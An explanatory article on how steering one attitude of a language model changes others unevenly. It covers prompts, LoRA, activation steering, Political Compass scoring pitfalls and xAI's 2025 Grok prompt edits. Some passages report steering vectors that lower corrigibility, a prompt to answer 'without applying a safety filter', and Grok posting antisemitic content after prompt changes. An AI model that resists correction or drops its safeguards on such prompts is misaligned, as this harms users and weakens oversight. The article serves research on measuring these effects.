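# Why Steering One Value of a Language Model Changes Others Unevenly

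## How a model's values are steered and how side effects are measured

The text that large language models write expresses attitudes toward such things as taxes, prison sentences, and the user's plans. Developers often want to change one of these attitudes in a finished model. They can edit its instructions, train it a little further, or alter its internal state while it runs. Other attitudes often change too, even though the developers didn't target them.

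Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning answer in dry academic prose, and then asked it about other subjects. They scored the political lean of its answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Answers on criminal justice moved 0.32 toward the right, answers on the environment 0.25 and answers on cultural taste 0.13, though the training data covered none of these subjects. The margins of error for criminal justice and the environment overlap, so their order is uncertain, but answers on criminal justice clearly moved further than answers on cultural taste.

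The target effect is the change in the attitude that the developers meant to steer. Spillover is any change in other attitudes. An inversion is spillover that goes against how two attitudes are usually associated in people. For example, people who favor lower taxes tend to favor less environmental regulation, so it would be an inversion if steering a model toward lower taxes made it more supportive of environmental regulation.

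Here, a model's "value" means a stable pattern of answers and choices. A model values low taxes, for example, if it keeps choosing and defending them across rewordings and repeated runs. The measurements below don't show whether the model has any inner conviction. Even stable answers can be hard to get. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) points to research in which a model's choices look more like context-dependent rules of thumb than fixed preferences. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a change of wording, language or answer format can move a model's position on a political questionnaire.

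### Four interventions

A model's output depends on its weights, its input text, and its activations. The weights are the billions of numbers set by training, and the activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from the weights and the text. System prompts and few-shot examples change the text, fine-tuning changes the weights, and activation steering changes the activations directly.

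A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. The model processes it as text, and the original behaviour returns if the developer deletes it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of system prompts on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, meaning a model's willingness to accept changes to itself. With no system prompt, the model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. A prompt that asked for corrigibility raised this to 0.79, while a prompt that asked for the opposite lowered it only to 0.53.

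Few-shot prompting puts example questions with the desired kind of answers in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Unlike the instruction "Argue for free markets", five answers that argue for free markets don't name their target, which matters for spillover. A conservative or an economics professor could have written the same five answers, and the model may continue any pattern the examples share.

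Fine-tuning leaves the same ambiguity and makes the result permanent. The developer collects prompts with the answers the model should give. For each answer, a training program computes the probability the model assigns to each token, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. It repeats this over the whole dataset, often several times. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 is a new set of 175 billion numbers.

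The expense led Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, to a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. They freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it. Where the layer used to turn an input x into W₀x, it now computes

W₀x + BAx.

A square matrix of the width used in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold only about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using four columns and rows and adding to only two of the matrices in each layer. Although the addition is small, BA acts on every input that passes through the layer, whether the text is about interest rates or prisons, and nothing in the method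 confines the change to the subject of the training data.

Activation steering relies on how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes information through its stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a list of numbers. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running sum is called the residual stream. Teachers at Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credit the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because all layers add to the same list, early layers can leave information there for later ones. *Talking Heads* describes models that write features into small subspaces of the stream, where later layers read them. Anyone with access to the running model can also write to the stream.

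What to write comes from a subtraction. Panickssery and colleagues took questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They ran the model once on the question followed by the letter of the corrigible answer and once on the same question followed by the other letter. Both times they recorded the activations in one layer at the position of the letter. Then they subtracted the second record from the first and averaged over all the questions:

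v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer that shows the behaviour) − a(question, answer that shows the opposite)]

Here a is the recorded activation, N is the number of pairs and v is the steering vector. The two texts in a pair differ by a single letter, so the effects of subject, phrasing and length cancel out. An earlier method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used a single pair of prompts, such as one for love and one for hate. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes more of the noise, but it keeps anything that accompanies the behaviour throughout the data. If the corrigible answer were also the more polite one in every pair, the vector would contain politeness too, and adding it would make the model more polite as well as more corrigible.

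To steer the model, the developer adds αv to the activation h in the chosen layer at every token after the prompt. The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. With α at −1, 0 and +1, the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer was 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83. Combining the vector with the favourable system prompt raised it to 0.93. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the probabilities without a system prompt were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector meant to increase the behaviour slightly reduced it. A study of spillover therefore has to check first that steering changed the target behaviour in the intended direction.

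### The transfer matrix

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) presents its results in a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each value steered toward and a column for each value measured. The entry in row i and column j is the model's score on questions about value j when steered toward value i, minus its unsteered score on the same questions. Entries on the diagonal are target effects, and all other entries are spillover.

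The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a developer steers a model toward three positions that conservative voters tend to hold together, and measures how much the share of answers favouring each one changes.

| Steered toward | Low taxes | Long sentences | Fewer environmental rules | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | +0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Long sentences | +0.20 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
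| Fewer environmental rules | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.10 |

In the top row, the model's answers on taxes follow the target, its answers on sentencing do not move, and its answers on environmental rules invert. These effects average to zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that steering toward low taxes had no effect, and would miss two strong effects in opposite directions. Leaving out the diagonal, which holds each target's effect on itself, does not solve this, because the spillover effects in the bottom row are −0.10 and +0.10, which also average to zero. The matrix is also asymmetric, since steering toward long sentences raises support for low taxes by 0.20, while steering toward low taxes does not change support for long sentences.

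Published summaries often average side effects across values, which can hide changes in individual ones. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steer answers about climate policy toward one of four concerns, such as social justice or technology and economics, and ask a judge whether the steered or the unsteered answer stresses a given concern more. The target effect is the share of comparisons that the steered answer wins on the intended concern, and the spillover is the average share it wins on the other three. For both, 50% means no change. Uncorrected steering of a small Llama model gave a target effect of 55.2% and a spillover of 49.4%. The difference between the two is a sensible measure of how specific an intervention is, but a spillover near 50% can mean either that the other three concerns barely changed or that one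 rose while another fell. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that aggregate metrics hid a similar problem in work on social bias, where steering fine-tuned models against stereotypes mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

Some steering vectors move every value a lot, which inflates a whole row of the raw table, and some values are easy to move, which inflates a whole column. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore subtract row and column averages before they look for relations between particular values. A negative number in the adjusted table means less movement than expected, which may or may not be movement in the opposite direction. In the invented table, steering toward low taxes did not change support for long sentences, yet the adjusted figure is about −0.07 (with the overall average added back) because that support rose under the other two interventions.

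Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built a matrix of this kind for 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, concision and initiative, on three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They steered each behaviour at five strengths and had another language model, called an LLM judge, rate every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 answers per model. Each cell records how the score changes over the usable range of strengths. Only 47 to 52 of the 67 behaviours, depending on the model, responded to their own vector. Among the pairs they could test, 33% to 50% showed reliable spillover, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points.

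Two findings by Ong and colleagues bear on how to interpret any transfer matrix. First, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounts for about 64% of the variation in their matrix, so dozens of apparently separate side effects are largely one change of manner, though roughly half of the reliable effects survive when they remove it. Second, two values can affect each other in opposite directions. Where steering A reliably moved B and steering B reliably moved A, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. On the smallest model, steering toward thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Correlations between traits in people are symmetric, so if thorough people tend to admit doubt, people who admit doubt tend to be thorough. In every pair with opposite signs, one of the two effects must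 therefore run against whatever association the traits have in people. The similarity between two steering vectors is also symmetric, and in these models it explained at most 23% of the variation in spillover.

### What can pass for a changed value

A number in a transfer matrix can change for reasons that have little to do with attitudes, most obviously because steering has made the model less coherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence against about 88 for prompted ones, and their relevance to the question fell by almost half. Panickssery and colleagues limited their steering multipliers because larger ones made the text worse. This matters most on two-option questions, where an incoherent model still has to pick an option. If a model chooses the left-leaning option on 80% of questions about crime and 30% of questions about taxes, steering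 it so strongly that it answers at random moves both figures to 50%. The model then appears to have shifted 30 points to the right on crime and 20 points to the left on taxes, which looks like an inversion. Researchers guard against this by scoring coherence separately. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), the judge is instructed to use a scale from 0, for text that isn't valid English, to 100, which a clear answer can receive even if it is wrong.

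Another possibility is that the model becomes more willing to state opinions. Companies train their chat models to hold back on politics. Anthropic describes training Claude to be even-handed, including the idea that it isn't Claude's place to push people to question their perspectives, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. A judge will place such a model near the middle of a left-right scale. If fine-tuning or steering weakens this restraint, the model states opinions it previously withheld, and its score moves even if it would have expressed the same opinions under pressure before. Pan and colleagues worry about a related outcome, in which every steering request makes answers more opinionated in all areas. One remedy is to score the model's willingness to state opinions separately from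 the political leaning of those opinions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's scheme has five categories and separates political opinions that the model voices as its own from one-sided coverage and from unjustified refusals.

Refusals distort a model's average answer because the average includes only the questions it answers. Suppose a model declines the 40 most heated of 100 questions about crime and leans left on the other 60. After fine-tuning, it answers the same 60 as before and leans right on the 40 it used to decline. The average has moved right, although none of the model's earlier answers have changed. Counting refusals as neutral answers doesn't solve this, because the average still moves when the model becomes less reticent. The refusal rate therefore needs to be reported separately, before and after fine-tuning. Developers also can't easily predict which vectors will change that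 rate. A common check is to measure how similar a vector is to the model's refusal direction, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect.

The measured size of a side effect also depends on which model judges the answers. Graham and colleagues scored their answers with GPT-4.1, the same model they had fine-tuned, and later repeated the scoring with three others. The judges agreed on direction in 97% to 99% of the cells that had shown a significant shift, but they disagreed on size. Averaged over ten subjects, GPT-4o scored the shift as 0.14 for the model trained on right-leaning economics and 0.24 for its left-leaning counterpart, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored them as 0.21 and 0.15. The two judges therefore disagreed about which version had moved further. Agreement between model judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. In Ong and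 colleagues' study, a second judge ranked the answers much as the first had, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but blind human ratings reproduced the ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviours.

Forced choices between two printed options don't need a judge, only a program that reads the chosen letter, but the order of the options can greatly affect the result. The model trained on right-leaning economics chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time when it came second and 62% of the time when it came first. Graham and colleagues had measured a rightward shift of 38 points with one fixed order; averaging over both orders reduced it to 27.

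### Controls

Many of these distortions come with any intervention, and a developer can subtract them by using a control model. The developer trains a second copy of the model on neutral answers to the same questions, matching the number of examples, the tone and the training settings, and uses this copy instead of the untouched original as the baseline. Without this control, the developer can easily attribute a change to the political content of the data when any data would have caused it. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on the 62-statement questionnaire, but that the political content of the training data made no distinct difference.

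Graham and colleagues trained such a control on balanced economics answers, and it also moved right, by 0.11 on crime and 0.10 on the environment. Subtracting those figures reduces the shifts from the start of this section to 0.21 and 0.15, so between a third and two fifths of the original effect does not depend on the right-leaning slant. They suggest that even balanced economics carries some right-leaning implications. Tone also seems to play a part, since a control with the same content in an ordinary chatbot voice moved only 0.03 and 0.04. The team also asked the models questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and the right-leaning model moved by only 0.02. This mainly checks the measurement rather than the training, because a judge that scored neutral answers as political would have reported a shift on these questions too.

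For steering, the usual control is a random vector of the same length, as in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026). In experiments by Ong and colleagues, random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points, while the reliable effects of real vectors had a median of at least 0.20, so the spillover does not come simply from disturbing the model. This control is a fairly weak test, because real vectors share a tendency to make answers more elaborate or more terse, which random vectors may lack. A vector for an unrelated trait, extracted in the same way, would be a harder test.

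## Moving a model on the political compass

Many studies of a model's politics use the Political Compass Test, a free online questionnaire that the journalist Wayne Brittenden launched in 2000. It returns two numbers, so researchers can plot a model before and after an intervention and see how far it moved. But the test combines 62 answers into those two numbers, so opposite changes can cancel out and hide spillover.

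### From answers to coordinates

The test consists of one-sentence propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". The respondent answers each with strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website returns an economic coordinate from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social coordinate from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

The site keeps its scoring rule private, but outsiders can work it out. For *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues submitted 372 sets of random answers, recorded the coordinates that came back, and fitted a formula that predicts new results almost exactly. Each coordinate is a sum:

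coordinate = c + Σ w_q(a_q)

Here a_q is the answer to proposition q, w_q(a_q) is the number of points that answer carries, and c is a constant. In this reconstruction, 18 propositions count toward the economic axis, 43 count toward the social axis, and one, about stopping monopolies, counts toward neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic item moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social item moves the social coordinate by 0.47 points. Agreement counts as left-wing on nine economic items and right-wing on the other nine, but it moves the social score in the same direction on 31 of the 43 social items. A model that strongly disagreed with every proposition would be at the economic centre and more than four points from the social centre.

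Similar quizzes differ mainly in the scores they calculate. IDRlabs' *8 Values Political Test* has four axes: equality against markets, nation against globe, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) explains that in quizzes of this type, the five possible answers count from −2 to +2 and each item has its own effect on the axes. The totals become percentages split between the two ends of each axis, so a respondent with 86% for equality has 14% for markets. IDRlabs' Ideologies Test has 29 statements and, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the respondent's percentage match with more than ten ideologies.

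A program usually gives such a test to a model by sending each statement in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. It adds the permitted answers and an instruction to choose one. If the model replies in prose, a second model can match the reply to an option. In their main experiment, Debevc and colleagues compute the expected coordinate from the probabilities that the model assigns to the four answer labels, instead of using a reply.

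### Three versions of GPT-3.5

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chat models 11 political tests, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged a left-libertarian score of −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social axis. Rozado then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo toward three political positions, with two passes over the data each time, and gave the fine-tuned models the same tests. The last column covers the four tests that use two axes: the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz, the Political Coordinates Test and the Eysenck Political Test.

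| Model | Training text | Snippets | Tokens | Position on the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | Left-leaning magazines and books, synthetic left-leaning answers | 34,434 | 7.6 million | Left-leaning regions |
| RightWingGPT | Right-leaning magazines and books, synthetic right-leaning answers | 31,848 | 6.8 million | Right-leaning regions |
| DepolarizingGPT | Material from a think tank that tries to integrate left and right, synthetic answers in the same spirit | 14,293 | 17.1 million | Closer to the centre on average |

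LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT started from the same model and trained on similar amounts of text, so the gap between them must come mostly from what the text contained. This is convincing evidence that fine-tuning can place a model on the political map. It is little evidence about spillover, because the training text covered politics broadly. *The Atlantic* and *National Review*, for example, both publish on taxes, prisons and religion. When RightWingGPT gave a conservative answer about punishment, it may have learned that answer directly rather than carried it over from another subject. Rozado also didn't train a version on nonpolitical text, so we can't tell how far fine-tuning alone, whatever the text, would have moved GPT-3.5.

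### Neutral training data moves the score too

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues added that control in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. They used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune four open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3), each on eight datasets. The datasets were a neutral control and a political target for each of four tasks.

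| Task | Neutral control | Political target |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews with positive or negative labels | News articles with left, right or centre labels |
| Conversation | General dialogues | Political conversations between US voters and language models |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | Political news |

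Including the original, this made nine versions of each model. The team gave each version the test with ten wordings of the question, such as "What is your view on the following proposition", and eight combinations of generation settings. Some fine-tuned models failed to answer some propositions, so the team discarded those tests and kept 2,693 of 2,880.

The main tool was a two-way analysis of variance, which splits each score into parts:

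score = μ + P_i + F_j + (PF)_ij + ε

μ is the overall average, P_i is the effect of wording i, F_j is the effect of being fine-tuned or not, and ε is the leftover noise. The interaction term, (PF)_ij, is there because fine-tuning might move the score under one wording and leave it alone under another. For each term the method compares the variation it accounts for with the noise, and gives the probability of a result at least that large if the term had no real effect.

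Wording had a significant effect on both axes for all four models, and fine-tuning did in every case except Falcon's economic score. Only Gemma and Mistral showed a significant interaction between the two, on both axes, although the paper's summary treats the interaction as a general finding. Falcon showed none on either axis (p = 0.89 and 0.34). Llama 3 didn't either, though its economic result was close (p = 0.051, compared with 0.47 on the social axis). Comparing Gemma or Mistral before and after fine-tuning with a single prompt may therefore give a result that holds only for that prompt.

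Kamal and colleagues counted significant shifts in the compass score in 26 of 32 cases (four models, four tasks, two axes) after training on the neutral control datasets, and in 24 after training on the political ones. On the 8 Values test, the counts were 45 of 64 for the neutral datasets and 52 of 64 for the political ones. They conclude that the scores change regardless of the content of the training data. They argue that the validity of such a test is doubtful, because people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, yet models do according to the test.

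Some of those shifts were large. After training on mathematics problems, Mistral moved 21 percentage points on the axis between equality and markets and 17 on the axis between tradition and progress. Fine-tuning may have made the answers more random, which would pull every 8 Values score toward 50% and make a left-leaning model appear to move right. The discarded tests suggest that some of the models had become worse at answering.

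But the content of the fine-tuning data did make some difference. The counts show whether a score moved, but not in which direction. General dialogues moved Llama 3's social score by 0.77 points, while political conversations moved it 1.48 points in the opposite direction. On the social axis, the neutral and political versions of a model differed significantly in at least 13 of 16 pairs. The political datasets also had no common slant. One of them trained models to label news as left, right or centre, which gives no reason to expect a shift in either direction. The study therefore tests whether text *about* politics has a special effect, but not what one-sided text does. It does show that a shift on the compass after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model learned something political, unless a matched control moved less or not at all.

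### The dispute over forced answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) criticized the use of the compass on language models in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, the most compliant of ten models gave a usable answer to 76% of the propositions, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave a usable answer to only one. Most of the unusable replies included a statement that the model could not express an opinion. They argue that it is odd to infer a model's values from the side it picks when forced, since by default it would pick none.

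They then reworded the question but kept the proposition the same. Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives" a proposition, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its position from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). For both Mistral and GPT-3.5, the two wordings with the most distant results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's own 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers across wordings on 23 of the 62 propositions.

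In the last experiment, the models wrote free text, such as a blog post that had to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. Multiple choice seems to have made these models more agreeable. Agreeing with most of the social items moves the score in the same direction, so a general drop in agreement shifts the social coordinate even if the drop has nothing to do with politics. Such a drop explains the economic changes less easily, because the economic items are balanced in this respect and about two thirds of the changes there went from left to right.

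Rozado accepts that forced choice is a fair objection but rejects the "spinning arrow" claim that the results are unstable. In those 2,640 test runs, which put randomly chosen text around each question, scores typically varied by about 7% between retakes. Most tests agreed that most models lean left, although the Nolan Test placed most of them in the centre. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, which rests on millions of responses, defends the compass on practical grounds, arguing that fixed choices make comparison on that scale consistent and affordable.

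The two sides disagree less than it seems. Mistral and GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten of Röttger and colleagues' wordings, so the general direction is fairly robust, though the exact position isn't. This helps show whether chat models lean left. It is much less useful for measuring spillover, where the effect of interest may be a point or two, and changing a verb in the prompt moved Mistral at least that far.

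How stable a score looks also depends on what the researcher varies. Bućan and colleagues cite an audit of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues, which held the persona fixed and varied the wording. Differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Bućan and colleagues instead held the wording fixed and used the system prompt to give seven commercial models 12 ideological personas. The personas accounted for 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, and differences between models for less than 3%. A large share was expected, because the personas were meant to span the political range. Still, a compass position describes a model under particular instructions, and new instructions can move it far. Debevc and colleagues placed Gemma 3 12B at −2.7 on the economic axis without a persona. It moved to +6.9 with a laissez-faire persona and −7.4 with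 a Marxist one.

Later studies handle the instability mostly by measuring it. Debevc and colleagues gave the test under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other features, and reversed the options and their labels so that a preference for the first option or the letter A would average out. Graham and colleagues, who gave their economics-trained models the compass and the German Wahl-O-Mat questionnaire, averaged over both answer orders. Changing only the language often moved Debevc and colleagues' scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the official translations may not be equivalent, so the model may not be the cause. Scores can also depend on who appears to be asking, so *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) recommends varying the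 asker's identity and reporting how much the score changes.

Other researchers measure political lean with different tests. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), judges score what models write during multi-turn role-play. Seven of the eight models still came out left of centre, which supports Rozado on the general direction. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) finds that a model's measured lean depends on whether it responds to a Swiss election questionnaire or to concrete referendum proposals.

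### Opposite changes in one score

Better sampling doesn't prevent cancellation, which comes from adding up the answers. An invented example uses a 16-item questionnaire, with each item scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), and a model that a developer has fine-tuned on free-market economics.

| Subject | Items | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and markets | 8 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
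| Crime and punishment | 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Family and religion | 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| All items | 16 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The training worked, but it pushed everything else the other way, and the composite score hides both changes.

Something similar occurs in real models, at least before they are steered. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters by having the models vote on bills in Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions. Many models looked moderate overall because their strong positions on different topics offset each other. A model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another. Rozado also notes that a score near the centre can have different causes. DepolarizingGPT appears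 to score there because its answers are moderate, while base models, which have had no chat training, do so because their answers conflict or make little sense.

The Political Compass Test would show the uneven change in the invented case because it scores economic and social items separately. The model would move right on the economic axis and toward the libertarian end of the social axis. The compass is in effect a transfer matrix with two columns, which can be enough to reveal uneven steering. Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as an authoritarian leftist. Leaving out the smallest model, whose answers were at chance throughout, about 74% of the economic answers pointed left as requested. Only 48% of the social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction, close to the 50% expected by chance.

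Opposite changes can also cancel out within a single axis. The social axis mixes punishment, sex, religion, race and schooling. If a model went from one extreme to the other on four items about punishment, and made the opposite switch on four items about sex, the two groups would each shift the coordinate by about 1.9 points in opposite directions, and it would hardly move. A study of uneven spillover needs to find changes like these. Only two of the 62 propositions mention the environment or climate, so a large change in views on those subjects would be difficult to see in either coordinate.

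A coordinate can also move without any opinion changing sides. When told to answer as a centrist, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly" on 21% of the economic items instead of 61%, but the share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. In another of Debevc and colleagues' tests, a prompt told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, all 12 model variants moved 0.6 to 3.1 points toward authoritarianism on the social axis. The individual answers suggest that the prompt made models agree more with statements in general, including ones unrelated to authoritarianism. Without a persona, agreement rose by more than one step on the four-step scale for statements about racial superiority and the advantages of a one-party state, but also for the claim that astrology explains many things.

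A compass score is useful for studying uneven spillover mainly when the steering targets one axis and the other axis moves differently from a matched control under the same range of prompts. The attitudes behind a coordinate may change even if the coordinate does not. To check for such changes, researchers can group the test's 62 answers by subject and report each group separately. The groups are small, with only five propositions on religion and six on sex, so a change in one group should count as spillover only if it persists across many rewordings of the propositions.

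## Grok's prompt edits in 2025

In 2025 the New York Times tested Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, and grouped its answers by subject. Musk had complained that summer about Grok's progressive answers, and xAI had repeatedly rewritten its system prompt. By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers to 41 political questions had moved right, but about a third had moved left. xAI changed several parts of the product within a few days, so although this pattern looks like uneven steering, it is hard to tell which change caused which shift.

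### From the May incident to the July rollback

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub. xAI keeps prompts there for both its chat assistant and the bot that replies to posts on X. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reports that xAI never released the altered prompt behind the May incident.

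In June, Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this was true, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He also asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training, so he meant to change the model's weights as well as its instructions.

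Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added two instructions to the public prompt. One told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The other told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them well. The May prompt had already warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, so the July additions went further in the same direction.

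On 8 July, Grok's replies on X praised Adolf Hitler, called Grok "MechaHitler" and repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims that day, and the bot stopped posting text. More changes followed within a week.

| Date in July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | xAI adds the instructions on media bias and politically incorrect claims |
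| 8 | xAI removes the instruction on politically incorrect claims |
| 9 | xAI replaces Grok 3 with a new model, Grok 4 |
| 11 | New instructions tell Grok to act more independently and not to trust mainstream media blindly |
| 15 | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows politically incorrect claims, and tells Grok 4 not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs |

News reports disagree about the last edit. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI restored Grok's permission to make politically incorrect claims, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI removed it. Both may be right, because the chat assistant and the bot on X have separate prompts.

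### Which instructions caused the antisemitic posts

Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who follows Grok's prompts on his blog, first guessed that the two published instructions were at fault. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI later blamed obsolete code in an update that was active for 16 hours instead. The company said the code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users.

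xAI had run ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour stops. It singled out three lines. One told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. On xAI's account, these lines made Grok continue whatever hostility it found in a thread. Willison notes that they were missing from the published prompts. Anyone who relied on GitHub would therefore have seen an edit on 6 July and antisemitic posts on 8 July, and would probably have blamed the wrong lines.

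xAI has an interest in blaming old code rather than a deliberate edit, but its next step fits that explanation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reproduces the revised prompt, which again allowed politically incorrect claims but now required empirical evidence. xAI evidently did not think this permission was dangerous on its own. The permission may still have worked together with the hidden lines, since both were probably active on 8 July.

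Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all, because a small prompt edit does not make other companies' models express Nazi views. If Bicking is right, the prompt triggered the behaviour only because xAI's training had left the model prone to it.

### The test with 41 questions

The Times published its results as "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image", according to WBUR (2025). Reporters recreated older versions of Grok by sending it the system prompts xAI had used on different dates through its API, the interface that lets other programs use a model. Along with these prompts, they sent questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that they analysed thousands of answers.

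One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. According to The Decoder, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when it had the 16 May prompt. With the 6 July prompt, it linked the left to more violent incidents. The response shifted to the right, but it also changed from a refusal to an answer.

FlowingData quotes the main result, that the rightward shifts were mostly on government and the economy and the leftward shifts mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder reports only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which could be true even if those answers had not moved. They do seem to have moved left, since heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also reports this, and adds that the gap between subjects grew. An average over all 41 questions would have hidden much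 of this, as composite scores on the political compass do. The social answers did not all move in the same direction, however. On 8 July Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", and by 11 July it answered that there were two.

The size of the measured shift also depends on the starting date. According to heise, the first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers clearly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days. Comparing 11 July with 8 July would therefore show a larger rightward shift than comparing it with early July. Some changes also came before the summer. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler said in May that Grok 3 was promoting fringe climate views that earlier versions had not.

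### The version without the public instructions

xAI also sold businesses a product called "Unprompted Grok", which lacked the public instructions. On the same questions it gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. If both products ran on the same weights, this comparison holds the model's training constant, along with the wording of the questions and the scoring. It is good evidence that the instructions gave the public version much of its slant.

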